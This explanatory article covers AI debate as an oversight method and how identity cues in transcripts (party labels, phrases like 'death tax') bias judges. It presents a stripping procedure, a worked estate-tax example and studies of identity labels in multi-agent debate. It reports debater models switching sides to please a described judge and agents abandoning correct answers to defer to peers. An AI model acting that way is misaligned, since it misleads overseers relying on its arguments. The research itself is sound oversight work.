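# Removing identity cues from AI debate transcripts and judging the content again

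## How the test works

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI system, picks the winner. Its inventors wanted a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer unaided. The judge doesn't need to know the answer, only to recognise which side argued better. On political questions, however, the judge may choose the side with the better argument or the side that sounds like the judge's own, and the verdict alone doesn't reveal which.

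An identity cue is anything in a transcript that tells the judge which political or social group a speaker or position belongs to, such as a mention of a party, a phrase that only one camp uses, or a speaker's name that the judge recognises. These cues make it easy to choose a side by group identity instead of by argument. To find out how much they matter, researchers can rewrite the transcript without them, give the new version to other judges, and see whether the verdicts change. Whether that change measures the effect of identity depends on how the transcript was rewritten and, less obviously, on how the change is calculated.

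### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two agents, each trained to maximise its own chance of winning. Both agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and the agents answer Alaska and Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider everything about Alaska and Bali, because the agents steer the exchange to the point that decides the choice.

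The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent trained to win should end up honest. The three researchers called this an empirical question and tested it only on a toy problem. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit a hidden image showed, taking turns revealing pixels to a weak image classifier. With six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and the lying side had to commit to its false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time.

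The image had a correct label, though, and that is how the researchers could count honest wins at all.

### Questions without an answer key

Debate experiments usually measure accuracy, but that isn't possible for a question like whether a state should raise its minimum wage, because the right verdict can't be looked up. Part of the dispute is factual, such as how many jobs would be lost, but no dataset can settle how to weigh those losses against higher pay for other workers.

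Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem. They worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic, and asked whether any reply could move a judge who already believed a false opening statement. They also granted that it is "easy to be skeptical that debate works for complex moral questions" while trusting it to tell a cat from a dog, and they listed experiments on value judgement with biased judges as future work. They suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy. That helps when judges err independently, but on a partisan question the result may just reflect the majority's politics.

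*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed two open questions about debate, one of which was whether its central assumption holds beyond easily checked facts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) similarly cautions that a model judge, meaning a language model that gives the verdict, may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from a persuasive or sycophantic argument on questions with no objective truth than in mathematics.

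Most experiments with opinionated judges have used claims with known correct answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views and people with sceptical views judged debates over claims about COVID-19 and climate. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% among the mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among the sceptics. It is encouraging that debate improved the accuracy of two opposed groups by about the same amount, but the claims had correct answers that both groups could move toward.

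Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used questions without an answer key. They gathered 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four language models each question repeatedly. They treated a model's most frequent answer as its prior belief. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer after a paraphrase, which left 145. Then they let each model choose a side and gave it a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's belief. For instance, one model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The models often switched from their earlier answer to the one the judge would presumably like, but they rarely did so without a description of the judge.

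Carro and colleagues recorded which side the debaters chose, but not how they phrased their speeches. But a debater that will change its position to suit a judge has the same reason to change its vocabulary, so identity cues may enter a transcript because they help the debater win.

Only the debaters received the description of the judge. The actual judge, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to stay objective, and it repeatedly chose the same side of a given question while the debaters and their speeches varied. Agreement averaged 85.9% when the debaters spoke in turn, 84.5% when they spoke simultaneously, and 77.7% in consultancy, a baseline in which a single model argues one side and answers the judge's questions. The researchers inferred that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

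That inference needs some discounting. The score runs from 50% to 100% and seems to count whichever side the judge chose more often, so a judge that chose at random would average about 64% over the eight consultancy trials per question, and about 61% and 58% over the twelve and twenty-four trials of the two debate formats. The observed scores are well above these averages. But a stable verdict is also what one would expect if one side of the question had the better case, and Carro and colleagues note that some positions may be easier to defend. Repeating a debate cannot separate a judge's leaning from an argument's strength, because that requires holding the argument fixed and changing something else.

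In the same experiments, debaters won more often when they defended their own prior beliefs. But when a second model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without knowing who had written them, it rated those that went against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Different models judged the debates and the single arguments, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the mismatch is another reason not to treat a debate verdict as a measure of how good the arguments were.

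### Three kinds of cue

Identity cues differ in where they sit and in how much of the argument comes away with them.

A **source label** is the speaker's name, party or model name printed above a speech. It can be deleted without changing any word of the argument.

A **party marker** is a mention of a party, politician or camp within the speech, as in "Republicans have always understood this". An editor can usually cut it or replace it with a neutral description, except in a debate about a party's own record, where the name is part of the subject.

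**In-group language** consists of words and phrases that one political side uses and the other avoids. For example, American opponents of the estate tax call it the "death tax". Both names refer to the same tax, but "death tax" also implies that the state is taxing people for dying. An editor who replaces it removes that implication along with the identity cue. Much of the difficulty of the test comes from phrases like this.

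### The procedure

The basic version of the test has five steps.

1. Collect transcripts of AI debates on political questions. Label the sides consistently, for example so that side A is always the position that left-leaning voters tend to favour. Otherwise partisan effects in one debate cancel those in the next.
2. Strip the transcripts. Delete the source labels, and replace party markers and in-group language with wording that neither side owns. The result is the stripped transcript; the original stays as it was.
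3. Check the result. Readers compare the two versions for lost or altered claims, and other readers try to guess each speaker's politics from the stripped version alone.
4. Sort the judges by political leaning and, within each group, assign them at random to the original or the stripped version.
5. Compare the verdicts. The difference between verdicts on the original and on the stripped transcript is the verdict gap.

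*Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) used a check like the one in step 3, though not on debates. The study rewrote messages in online discussions to see how the changes affected a model's simulation of a user's stance. Three annotators examined 540 rewrites for whether each followed its assigned strategy, stayed coherent and kept to the same target. The study also included a plain paraphrase as a control, because any rewriting can alter fluency, length or a claim along with the feature it is meant to change.

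In step 4, each judge reads only one version, because a person who has just ruled on the original would remember that ruling when judging the stripped version. Random assignment makes the two groups of judges alike on average in everything except the text they read. A model judge can read both versions in separate sessions without remembering the first, which makes it inexpensive to use, but it is unclear whose judgment it represents.

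### Why the gap has to be computed by group

In an invented example with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning judges, the left-leaning judges pick side A 80% of the time when they read the original and 70% when they read the stripped version. The right-leaning judges pick it 30% and 40% of the time, respectively.

| Invented figures | Original | Stripped | Original minus stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
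| Left-leaning judges picking side A | 80% | 70% | +10 points |
| Right-leaning judges picking side A | 30% | 40% | −10 points |
| All judges picking side A | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Partisan split | 50 points | 30 points | 20 points |

The cues pushed each group toward its own side by ten points, but these effects cancelled in the pooled verdict, which is 55% with and without the cues, a gap of zero. The effect does appear in the partisan split, which is the difference in percentage points between how often left-leaning and right-leaning judges pick the same side. Removing the cues reduces the split from 50 points to 30. This reduction always equals the left-leaning group's verdict gap minus the right-leaning group's, here 10 − (−10) = 20.

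Another defect of the pooled figure is that it depends on which judges the researchers recruited. If 70% of the judges leaned left, the pooled figure would be 65% on the original and 61% on the stripped version, a gap of four points, even with the same transcripts and the same reactions from judges.

This kind of cancellation occurs in practice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a technical topic, then compared its accuracy before and after it read a debate. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 52.27% to 50.75%. But accuracy rose from 91.41% to 93.43% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13.13% to 8.08% among those with the false belief, so the two groups ended further apart. Consultancy brought the groups closer together.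 Overall accuracy fell from 51.5% to 48%, while one group fell from 92% to 75% and the other rose from 11% to 21%. These comparisons are before and after an exchange, not between two versions of a transcript, but the changes cancel in the same way.

Writing a belief into the instructions put the model judges 78 points apart before they had read any of the debate. Human judges in the same study, about half of whom began with the false belief, improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. A model instructed to answer as a partisan may be much harder to persuade than a real partisan, and a small verdict gap among such models would be weak evidence about people.

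In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) applies the same reasoning to single AI answers. He counts a response to a controversial question as neutral when it wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views and that approval is balanced between them. Balance matters because an answer that one group loves and the other hates can still have a decent average approval. He tested the definition with 7,434 participants.

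In the example, some of the 30-point split that remains after identity cues are removed may reflect differences in values. Two people can accept every factual claim in a minimum-wage debate, understand both speeches and still choose differently, because one cares more about pay and the other more about jobs. Rewriting the speeches would not close that part of the split, and there seems to be little reason to want it closed.

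Prior beliefs about the facts could account for another part. A judge who is already convinced that higher minimum wages destroy few jobs will find one side's evidence more credible whoever presents it. Irving and colleagues worried about this belief bias. A good debate might reduce it, but removing identity cues from the transcript would not.

The rest may be residual cues, meaning identity cues that survived the stripping. Readers can infer politics from very little. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that language models inferred users' party alignment from what they had written on the site Debate.org. The data covered 3,511 users who had stated a party preference, and the debates ranged over religion, television and fashion as well as politics. Editors also cannot remove the cue given by the position itself. Most American judges know which party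 wants a higher minimum wage, and an editor could not hide that cue without also hiding the question being debated.

The verdict gap alone doesn't show how many of the 30 points come from each of these explanations. If all 30 come from values and prior beliefs, the stripping worked and identity cues accounted for 20 points of the original split. If many come from identity cues that the stripping missed, the true figure is higher than 20.

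As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole procedure on political AI debates, though researchers have carried out parts of it on other material. *Polistemics* (2026), which evaluates language models as sources of information about elections, replaced the names of German and Dutch parties with anonymous labels and measured how the models' scores changed for each party, but it did not involve debates. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a model reworded opinion headlines from the American broadcaster MSNBC to suit conservative readers. The nearest work on AI debates is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a preregistered experiment with a planned 400 participants, each of whom judged one debate. The researchers added a persuasive device unconnected to any party, such as jargon or extra length, to one side rather than removing anything.

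## One debate speech cleaned step by step

The American federal tax on inherited estates makes a good test case, because each party has its own name for it. Suppose that two AI systems debate whether Congress should repeal the tax and that both have learned to speak like partisans. The speeches below are fictional, and their facts are only the debaters' claims. The speech for repeal has the label "Republican debater" above it:

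> Republicans have fought the death tax for years, and with good reason. Take a couple who farm the same land for forty years and pay income tax on everything they make. When they die, the government taxes the farm itself, and their children may have to sell some of the land to pay. People who have earned something and paid tax on it have a right to leave it to their children. Congress should repeal the death tax.

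The speech against repeal has the label "Democratic debater":

> Democrats defend the estate tax because it is the main check on dynastic wealth. Take the heir to a billion-dollar fortune. Most of it is shares that the family bought long ago and never sold, so nobody has paid income tax on the gain. Without the estate tax, all of it goes to someone who did nothing to earn it. Nobody should start life with that much power over other people because of who their parents were. Congress should keep the estate tax.

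Before changing anything, the editor lists what each debater claims, including what a phrase implies without stating it.

| Kind of claim | For repeal | Against repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Party record | Republicans have long opposed the tax | Democrats defend the tax |
| Implied by a phrase | The tax falls on everyone who dies | Inherited fortunes resemble hereditary rule |
| Earlier taxation | The couple paid income tax on all they made | Nobody paid income tax on the gain in the shares |
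| Effect | Heirs may have to sell land to pay | The tax is the main check on inherited fortunes; without it, heirs receive them unearned |
| Moral premise | People have a right to leave their children what they earned and paid tax on | Nobody should start life with that much power because of their parents |
| Conclusion | Repeal the tax | Keep the tax |

The editor then works through both speeches in the same order, starting with the cues that are easiest to remove.

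### Labels and party names

Deleting the two labels removes no claim from the table. A label can give a judge legitimate information, such as what a vaguely described policy is likely to contain, but here the content is in the speeches themselves.

Party names take a little more work to remove. "Republicans have fought the death tax for years, and with good reason" becomes "There is good reason to oppose the death tax." This drops the claim about the party's record, but a party's long opposition to a tax is weak evidence that the tax is bad. Every other claim for repeal stays in the speech.

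The other speech needs more care because the debater originally reports why Democrats defend the tax. Removing the party name leaves "The estate tax is the main check on dynastic wealth", which the debater now asserts as fact instead of attributing to others. The edit keeps all the claims against repeal except the one about the party, but an opponent could now fairly demand evidence from the debater for the claim about dynastic wealth.

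### In-group phrases

To find partisan phrases in American politics, an editor can start from a count of how often each party uses them. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, searched the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of proceedings in Congress, for two- and three-word phrases that one party used much more than the other. They first dropped phrases that appeared very rarely or very often in newspaper headlines, which removed procedural formulas like "yield the remainder of my time". Then they ranked the rest by a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the parties' rates of use differ beyond what chance would produce, and kept the top 1,000. A plain ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have favoured phrases that one Republican said once and no Democrat said.

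"Death tax" came third on the Republican side. Republicans said it 365 times that year and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. So "estate tax" is in-group language too, even though it is the tax's legal name. An editor who took it for the neutral term would replace "death tax" in the speech for repeal and leave the other speech unchanged, so both debaters would use the term Democrats favored.

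The same counts show how much the choice of name reveals about a speaker's party. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2016), in *Measuring Polarization in High-Dimensional Data*, define the partisanship of speech as the probability that an observer with no initial leaning can expect to assign to a speaker's true party after hearing a single phrase. This measure can be applied to the two names alone. When Republicans named the tax, they said "death tax" 89% of the time, while Democrats did so 15% of the time. An undecided observer who hears "death tax" should therefore think the speaker is about 85% likely to be a Republican (odds of 89 to 15), and one who hears "estate tax" should think the speaker is about 88% likely to be a Democrat. Because members of each party sometimes use the name the other party prefers, the probability assigned to the true party averages 77%, up from 50% before the observer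 hears either name.

The editor needs to use the same description in both speeches, one that neither party uses as a slogan. "The federal tax on assets left at death" will do, though it is clumsy. "Inheritance tax" would be wrong, because that is a different tax, which some states charge heirs.

The implication of "death tax" was deliberate. Gentzkow and Shapiro quote a senior Republican staffer who recalled training members of Congress to use the term because it "sounds like it hits everyone", while "estate tax" seems to concern only the wealthy. The federal tax applies only to estates above a high threshold, so the implication is false. The editor therefore has no neutral option, because leaving the implication out makes the speech for repeal less persuasive, while writing it in would make the debater openly state a falsehood that the opponent could refute in one sentence.

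In a memo that Gentzkow and Shapiro also quote, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to speak of "personalizing" Social Security and never of "privatizing" it. He wrote that two-thirds of Americans wanted the first and only one-third the second, because "personalizing" suggests ownership and "privatizing" suggests a profit motive. His figures deserve some scepticism, since the memo promotes his own advice. But if he was even roughly right, such words can sway people who don't recognise them as party language. So when a verdict changes after an editor replaces an in-group phrase, part of the change may come from the lost implication and only part from the lost identity cue.

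"Dynastic wealth" is harder to detect. It isn't among the sixty most Democratic phrases that Gentzkow and Shapiro print, and their count covers only 2005. An editor would need a newer count or familiarity with partisan language. The plain replacement is "large fortunes that stay in the same family", which drops the comparison with hereditary rule.

A phrase list will also flag wording that the editor should keep. "Minimum wage" is one of the most Democratic phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record, but a debate about the minimum wage would be hard to conduct without it. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded one newspaper, the *Chicago Defender*, from their analysis because its score was so extreme, and much of that score came from the phrase "African American". These phrases predict a speaker's party because the parties talk about different subjects. In an AI debate both sides address the same question,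 so the subject can't distinguish them.

Replacing the phrases removes the two implied claims. The speech still contains its claims about earlier taxation and the effects of the tax, its moral premises and its conclusions.

### The example

Opponents of the tax have long talked about family farms and its defenders about rich heirs, so the farm and the billionaire heir each hint at the speaker's side. But each example also supports a claim. A farm can be worth a lot and yield little cash, which is why the children might have to sell land. When a fortune is in unsold shares, income tax has missed most of the gain.

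Cutting the examples would leave the claim about forced sales unsupported. It is better to replace each one with a less familiar case that serves the same purpose in the argument. A small business whose value is mostly in buildings and equipment can replace the farm, and "the largest estates" can replace the heir, as long as the editor keeps the detail about unsold shares.

The new version keeps the claims about earlier taxation and effects, but it loses something. Some judges care more about a farm that a family has worked for generations than about a warehouse, for reasons that may have nothing to do with party. The new version is also less vivid, which may make it less appealing to every judge. Using the same example in both speeches would remove the contrast between farmer and billionaire, but it would give one debater an example that doesn't fit its argument, because a typical small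 business isn't a holding of unsold shares.

### The moral premise and the conclusion

The editor can tone down the moral premises by replacing "People who have earned something and paid tax on it have a right to leave it to their children" with a statement about owners' freedom, and the line about an heir's power with a general statement about parents and power. Readers can still tell which camp is likely to hold each premise.

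Going further would damage the argument. If the moral premise is reworded as a report, as in "Some people believe that owners should be free to choose their heirs", the debater no longer asserts it, and the fact that some people hold a belief is no reason to repeal a tax. Deleting the premise has the same effect, because someone could accept that the couple paid income tax and that the children may have to sell part of the business, and still favour the tax. The case for repeal depends on the moral premise, from which a judge can also infer something about the speaker's politics, so no rewording can remove that cue and keep the argument.

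The conclusion has to stay too, even though it tells most readers the speaker's party. At the end of the last step, then, the claims about earlier taxation and effects, the moral premises and the conclusions all remain in some form. The speech for repeal now reads:

> There is good reason to oppose the federal tax on assets left at death. Take a couple who run a small business for forty years and pay income tax on everything they make. When they die, the government taxes the business itself, and if most of its value is in buildings and equipment, their children may have to sell part of it to pay. Owners should be free to leave what they have earned and paid tax on to whomever they choose. Congress should repeal the tax.

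And the speech against:

> The federal tax on assets left at death limits how much wealth stays in the same family. In the largest estates, most of the value is in shares that the owners bought long ago and never sold, so nobody has paid income tax on the gain. Without the tax, all of it goes to heirs who did nothing to earn it. People's power over others should not depend on who their parents were. Congress should keep the tax.

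### Checking for lost claims

Raters mark each claim on the list from the original speech as kept, changed or missing in the stripped version, then check the stripped version for claims that the editor added. It helps to have raters from both parties, because someone who dislikes a phrase may not notice that it expressed an argument.

In the example, the raters should find two changes to the speech against repeal that no step required. The speaker originally called the tax "the main check" on inherited fortunes but now says only that it "limits" how much wealth stays in a family, which is a weaker claim. The moral premise has become much broader and easier to attack, because the speaker's objection to an heir having "that much power" is now an objection to any power that depends on one's parents. The editor can repair both changes. The editor removed the party records and the two implied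 claims on purpose, but the raters should still list them as removed so that anyone reading the verdicts later knows what else changed.

Checking a cleaned speech claim by claim takes longer than giving it a single similarity rating, but a single rating can hide the loss of a claim the argument needs. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) used such ratings to test a system that rewrites online comments to hide the commenters' personal details. Its 50 participants compared rewritten texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning had been kept. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rating was 0.79 after one round of rewriting, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. But a speech that kept every sentence except its moral premise might still score well on such a scale, even though its conclusion would no longer follow.

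### Guessing the speaker's party

In the other check, fresh readers guess the speaker's party from the stripped speech. Their accuracy is compared with that of a second group, who see only the position: "Congress should repeal the federal tax on assets left at death". The editor should not aim for the 50% expected from chance, because the position alone is a strong clue to the speaker's party.

In an invented example, readers guess correctly 97% of the time from the original speech, 88% from the stripped speech, and 85% from the bare position. The original speech adds twelve points to the position alone, and the editor has removed nine of them. If readers of the stripped speech had also been right 85% of the time, its wording would have added no cue beyond the position itself.

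The moral premise, rather than the editing, may account for the remaining three points. To test this, a third group could read the position followed by a plain list of the claims. If they also guess correctly 88% of the time, the remaining cue is in the reasons, and further rewording would only damage the argument.

It is also easy to declare a match too soon. Telling 88% from 85% reliably takes about 2,000 readers in each group, and a study with fifty in each would probably find no significant difference even if one existed. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a gap they are willing to ignore and recruit enough readers to rule out a larger one.

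Accuracy is also uninformative when the position itself gives away the party. If 98% of readers can name the party from the bare position, the wording can barely raise that figure, though "death tax" may still affect how a judge reacts to the speaker. Asking readers how strongly partisan a speech sounds, as well as which party it comes from, would catch some of this effect.

### What readers and models can infer

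Speeches in Congress provide a benchmark for how much wording alone reveals about a speaker. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) estimated how often an observer who knew the parties' speech patterns could identify a member's party from a one-minute speech. The estimate was 54% in 1873–1875 and only 57% in 1989–1990, but it reached 73% by 2007–2009. The increase came more from the parties using different words for the same topic than from their choosing different topics. This helps an editor, who can change the words without changing the topic.

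The party of someone outside Congress is harder to guess from a single text. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, GPT-4o read one Debate.org argument at a time and guessed the writer's party with an F1 score of 0.647, where random guessing scores 0.5. On the arguments it was most confident about, it scored above 0.8. When the researchers combined several texts by the same person, debates about religion revealed almost as much as debates about politics (0.742 against 0.750), and both models in the study still did well after a filter removed openly political content from the non-political topics. But an AI debater's position on the estate tax reveals more about party than most of what these users wrote.

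A single argument can also reveal its place on the political spectrum. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 22 language models score 23,228 arguments from 0 (left) to 100 (right). The arguments came from 30 episodes of the BBC programme *Question Time*, where an audience questions a panel. To check the scores, they showed 934 pairs drawn from 100 of the arguments to 936 people, who said which argument in a pair was further left or further right. Agreement between each model's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On pairs where both the people and the models were confident, the best models reached about 0.85.

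Those numbers probably make the models look better than they are. The models had confidently classed all 100 arguments as political, and every annotator had agreed. In a larger sample, people agreed only weakly about whether an argument was political at all (0.305). The human ranking is also more stable than the individual judgements behind it. Two rankings, one from asking which argument was further left and the other from asking which was further right, agreed at 0.889, though all three annotators gave the same answer on only about a quarter of the pairs. The arguments had not been cleaned either, so the models could use in-group language as well as content. Still, the models were surely responding in part to the arguments themselves, which gives a reason to expect that even a perfectly reworded speech will sound left or right.

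Privacy research offers a closer parallel to the editor's work, because there the cues have been removed deliberately. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) asked language models to infer eight attributes, including age, income and location but not party, from people's comments on Reddit. GPT-4 got 85.5% right. When one commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", the model placed them in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that blanked out every place name it detected, and GPT-4 still located about 55% of the commenters, down from 86%. The tool helped most where people had stated a fact directly. Accuracy across the attributes fell by 41 points on the easiest cases but by only 8 on the hardest. Deleting party names from a debate speech is the same kind of cleaning, and "death tax" reveals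 a speaker's party much as "hook turn" revealed the commenter's city.

The rewriting system that the same group tested in 2024 tries to solve this with a loop. One model guesses the author's attributes from the text and explains which clues it used. A second model rewrites those passages, and the first guesses again. On a similar set of profiles, the commercial anonymiser had cut correct guesses from 86.7% to 66.3%, and five rounds of the loop cut them to 41.6%. The same model did worse after five rounds without the explanations than after two rounds with them. A plain paraphrasing model barely lowered the guesser's accuracy and hurt the text considerably, so an editor can't count on general rewording to remove identity cues.

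The loop suits debate speeches well, but it can remove too much. A model asked what reveals the speaker's identity would name "death tax" first, then perhaps the farm, then the moral premise and the conclusion, and a rewriter that kept removing what it named would be left with no argument. The rewriting can stop when the guesser's accuracy falls to that of readers who see only the position and the plain claims. Staab and colleagues had a similar problem. In one case the system had removed every mention that an author was female, but the guesser still inferred it from a comment about shades of lipstick, and they weren't sure whether to count such an author as anonymous. They also found that broad attributes were harder to hide than narrow ones. After three rounds the guesser could name the author's city 1.3% of the time but the country 46.1% of the time. A party is a broad attribute, and American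 readers have only two likely answers to choose from.

*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) describes comparing the original and anonymised texts fairly by asking the model the same questions about each and counting the difference in correct answers. For political speeches, a guesser who sees only the position argued should also answer these questions.

The guesser also has to be capable, because a weak one that finds nothing in a stripped speech doesn't show that a stronger judge would find nothing. In the 2023 study, the smallest version of Llama 2 inferred 51% of the attributes correctly and the largest 66%, well short of GPT-4. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, examined a language model's internal activity as it processed tweets by members of Congress and found a single direction that separated the parties. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet at random,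 that direction ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. The tweets hadn't been cleaned, so the result doesn't measure the cues left after cleaning, but it suggests that a model judge may register party without a label. A stripped transcript meant for a model judge should therefore be tested with a guesser at least as capable as that judge, and one meant for people should be tested with people as well.

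## Removing speaker names from debates between AI models

Deleting the labels above the estate-tax speeches left both arguments intact. Several research groups have made only that change in debates where labels mark each text as the reading model's own or another model's. One group also derived a formula for how much the label matters, so we can check what conditions must hold before a difference between two transcripts measures the effect of identity.

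In multi-agent debate, several language models (the agents, often copies of one model) answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. The group's answer is the one most agents end up with. Each agent is both a debater and a judge, with its next answer serving as its verdict, and there is no outside judge.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025; final version July 2026), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran debates between five copies of a model, each of which read one peer's answer. Their labelled prompt shows the agent its earlier response, introduced as its own most recent opinion, then the peer's response under a heading for other agents' opinions, and asks for an updated answer. The anonymised prompt lists the two responses as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2".

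One of the researchers' examples is a medical exam question about an infant with persistent diarrhoea. An agent correctly answers that the infant has a temporary lactase deficiency. Its peer also argues mostly for a lactose problem, but then picks fructose intolerance. With identity labels on the responses, the agent works through the case again and reaches the right answer, then switches to fructose intolerance after "considering the agents' opinions". Without the labels, it compares the two responses and keeps the right answer. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the effect, so it isn't evidence of how common the effect is.

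### Conformity and obstinacy

Choi and colleagues measure the effect using only cases in which an agent and its peer gave different answers. Conformity is the share of those cases in which the agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it keeps its own. The two can add up to less than 100% because an agent sometimes switches to a third answer. Conformity minus obstinacy, here called the conformity gap, ranges from 1 for an agent that always adopts the peer's answer to −1 for an agent that always keeps its own.

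A positive gap doesn't prove that the label had any effect. An agent that was unsure of its answer might adopt the peer's because it already thought that answer nearly as likely. To separate the two explanations, the researchers model what the agent believes. The agent holds some amount of belief in each possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. (Formally, the amounts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws a set of probabilities before it draws an answer.) Reading a response adds belief to the answer it supports. The agent's own earlier response adds an amount called the own weight, and the peer's response adds the peer weight. If labels matter, the two weights differ. When the agent and its peer disagree,

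> conformity = (belief in the peer's answer + peer weight) ÷ total belief
>
> obstinacy = (belief in the agent's own answer + own weight) ÷ total belief

The beliefs on top are those the agent held before reading. The total is what it holds afterwards, so it includes both weights. Subtracting one line from the other gives

> conformity gap = [(belief in the peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (peer weight − own weight)] ÷ total belief

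The belief terms would be there without any labels. An agent that cannot tell which response is its own has no reason to weight them differently, so in the anonymised arm the two weights should be equal and cancel. Subtracting the anonymised gap from the labelled gap then removes the belief terms as well, and leaves what Choi and colleagues call the identity bias coefficient:

> identity bias coefficient = labelled gap − anonymised gap = (peer weight − own weight) ÷ total belief

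A positive coefficient means the labels push the agent toward its peer, and a negative one means they push it toward its own earlier answer.

In an invented example, an agent holds 4 units of belief in its own answer, 2 in its peer's answer and 2 in all other answers.

| Invented figures | Labelled | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|
| Own weight | 0.5 | 1 |
| Peer weight | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total belief after reading | 10 | 10 |
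| Conformity | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Obstinacy | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Conformity gap | −0.10 | −0.20 |

The labels made the agent more deferential, even though it repeats its own answer more often than it adopts the peer's in both arms. The labelled gap alone, −0.10, would make the agent look stubborn, but the gap without labels is −0.20. The coefficient is therefore −0.10 − (−0.20) = 0.10, which equals (1.5 − 0.5) ÷ 10.

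### What the subtraction assumes

The belief terms cancel only if the agent's beliefs before reading are the same in both arms, which also requires the same mix of disagreements, and if the total after reading is the same. That total includes both weights, so removing the labels may shift weight from the peer's response to the agent's own but must not change their sum. Suppose the anonymised agent in the example reads more closely because it has to compare two unfamiliar texts, and gives each a weight of 2 instead of 1. The total rises to 12, the anonymised gap becomes −0.17, and the coefficient is 0.07 instead of 0.10, although the labels had the same effect as before.

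Removing speaker names should leave the rest of the prompt the same, but this experiment also changed the order of the responses. The labelled prompt always puts the agent's own response before the peer's, while the anonymised prompt puts them in random order. If models favour whichever response they read last, that preference would show up in the coefficient as deference to peers.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured the effects of label and order separately. They swapped the texts in the slots marked as the agent's own and as a peer's, without changing the wording, and independently moved the agent's own slot before or after the peers'. Moving the slot shifted the log-odds of the model choosing one answer over the other by at most 0.032 in any of three models, while swapping the texts shifted them by at least 0.749. So the order of the responses probably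 explains little of what Choi and colleagues found, although only one of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, appears in both studies.

### How far the labels moved the agents

Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions with known answers, covering graduate science, medicine, sentence completion and school mathematics. These are the identity bias coefficients:

| Model | Science | Medicine | Sentence completion | School maths |
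|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

The labels pushed agents toward their peers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. If the labels had no effect and each pair were equally likely to go either way, 18 or more would go toward peers about twice in 10,000 trials. The pairs share models and questions, so this figure somewhat overstates the evidence, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

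The largest effect came from Qwen-32B on the medical questions. With labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 0.024. The difference between the two gaps is 0.584. In the belief model, a coefficient of that size means that the peer's weight exceeds the agent's own by 58% of the agent's total belief after reading. The agent's prior belief can make up at most the remaining 42%, so one answer from a peer counted at least 1.4 times as much as the agent's entire prior belief. The peer was a copy of the same model with the same information, so nothing justified that much deference.

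The researchers also asked whether the deference did harm. They compared how often an agent abandoned a right answer when its peer was wrong with how often it corrected a wrong answer when its peer was right. For Qwen-32B on the medical questions, removing the labels cut the rate of abandoning right answers by 64.3% in relative terms and the rate of correcting wrong ones by only 14.9%. Most other pairs showed the same pattern, which suggests that without labels the agents attended more to the arguments in the responses.

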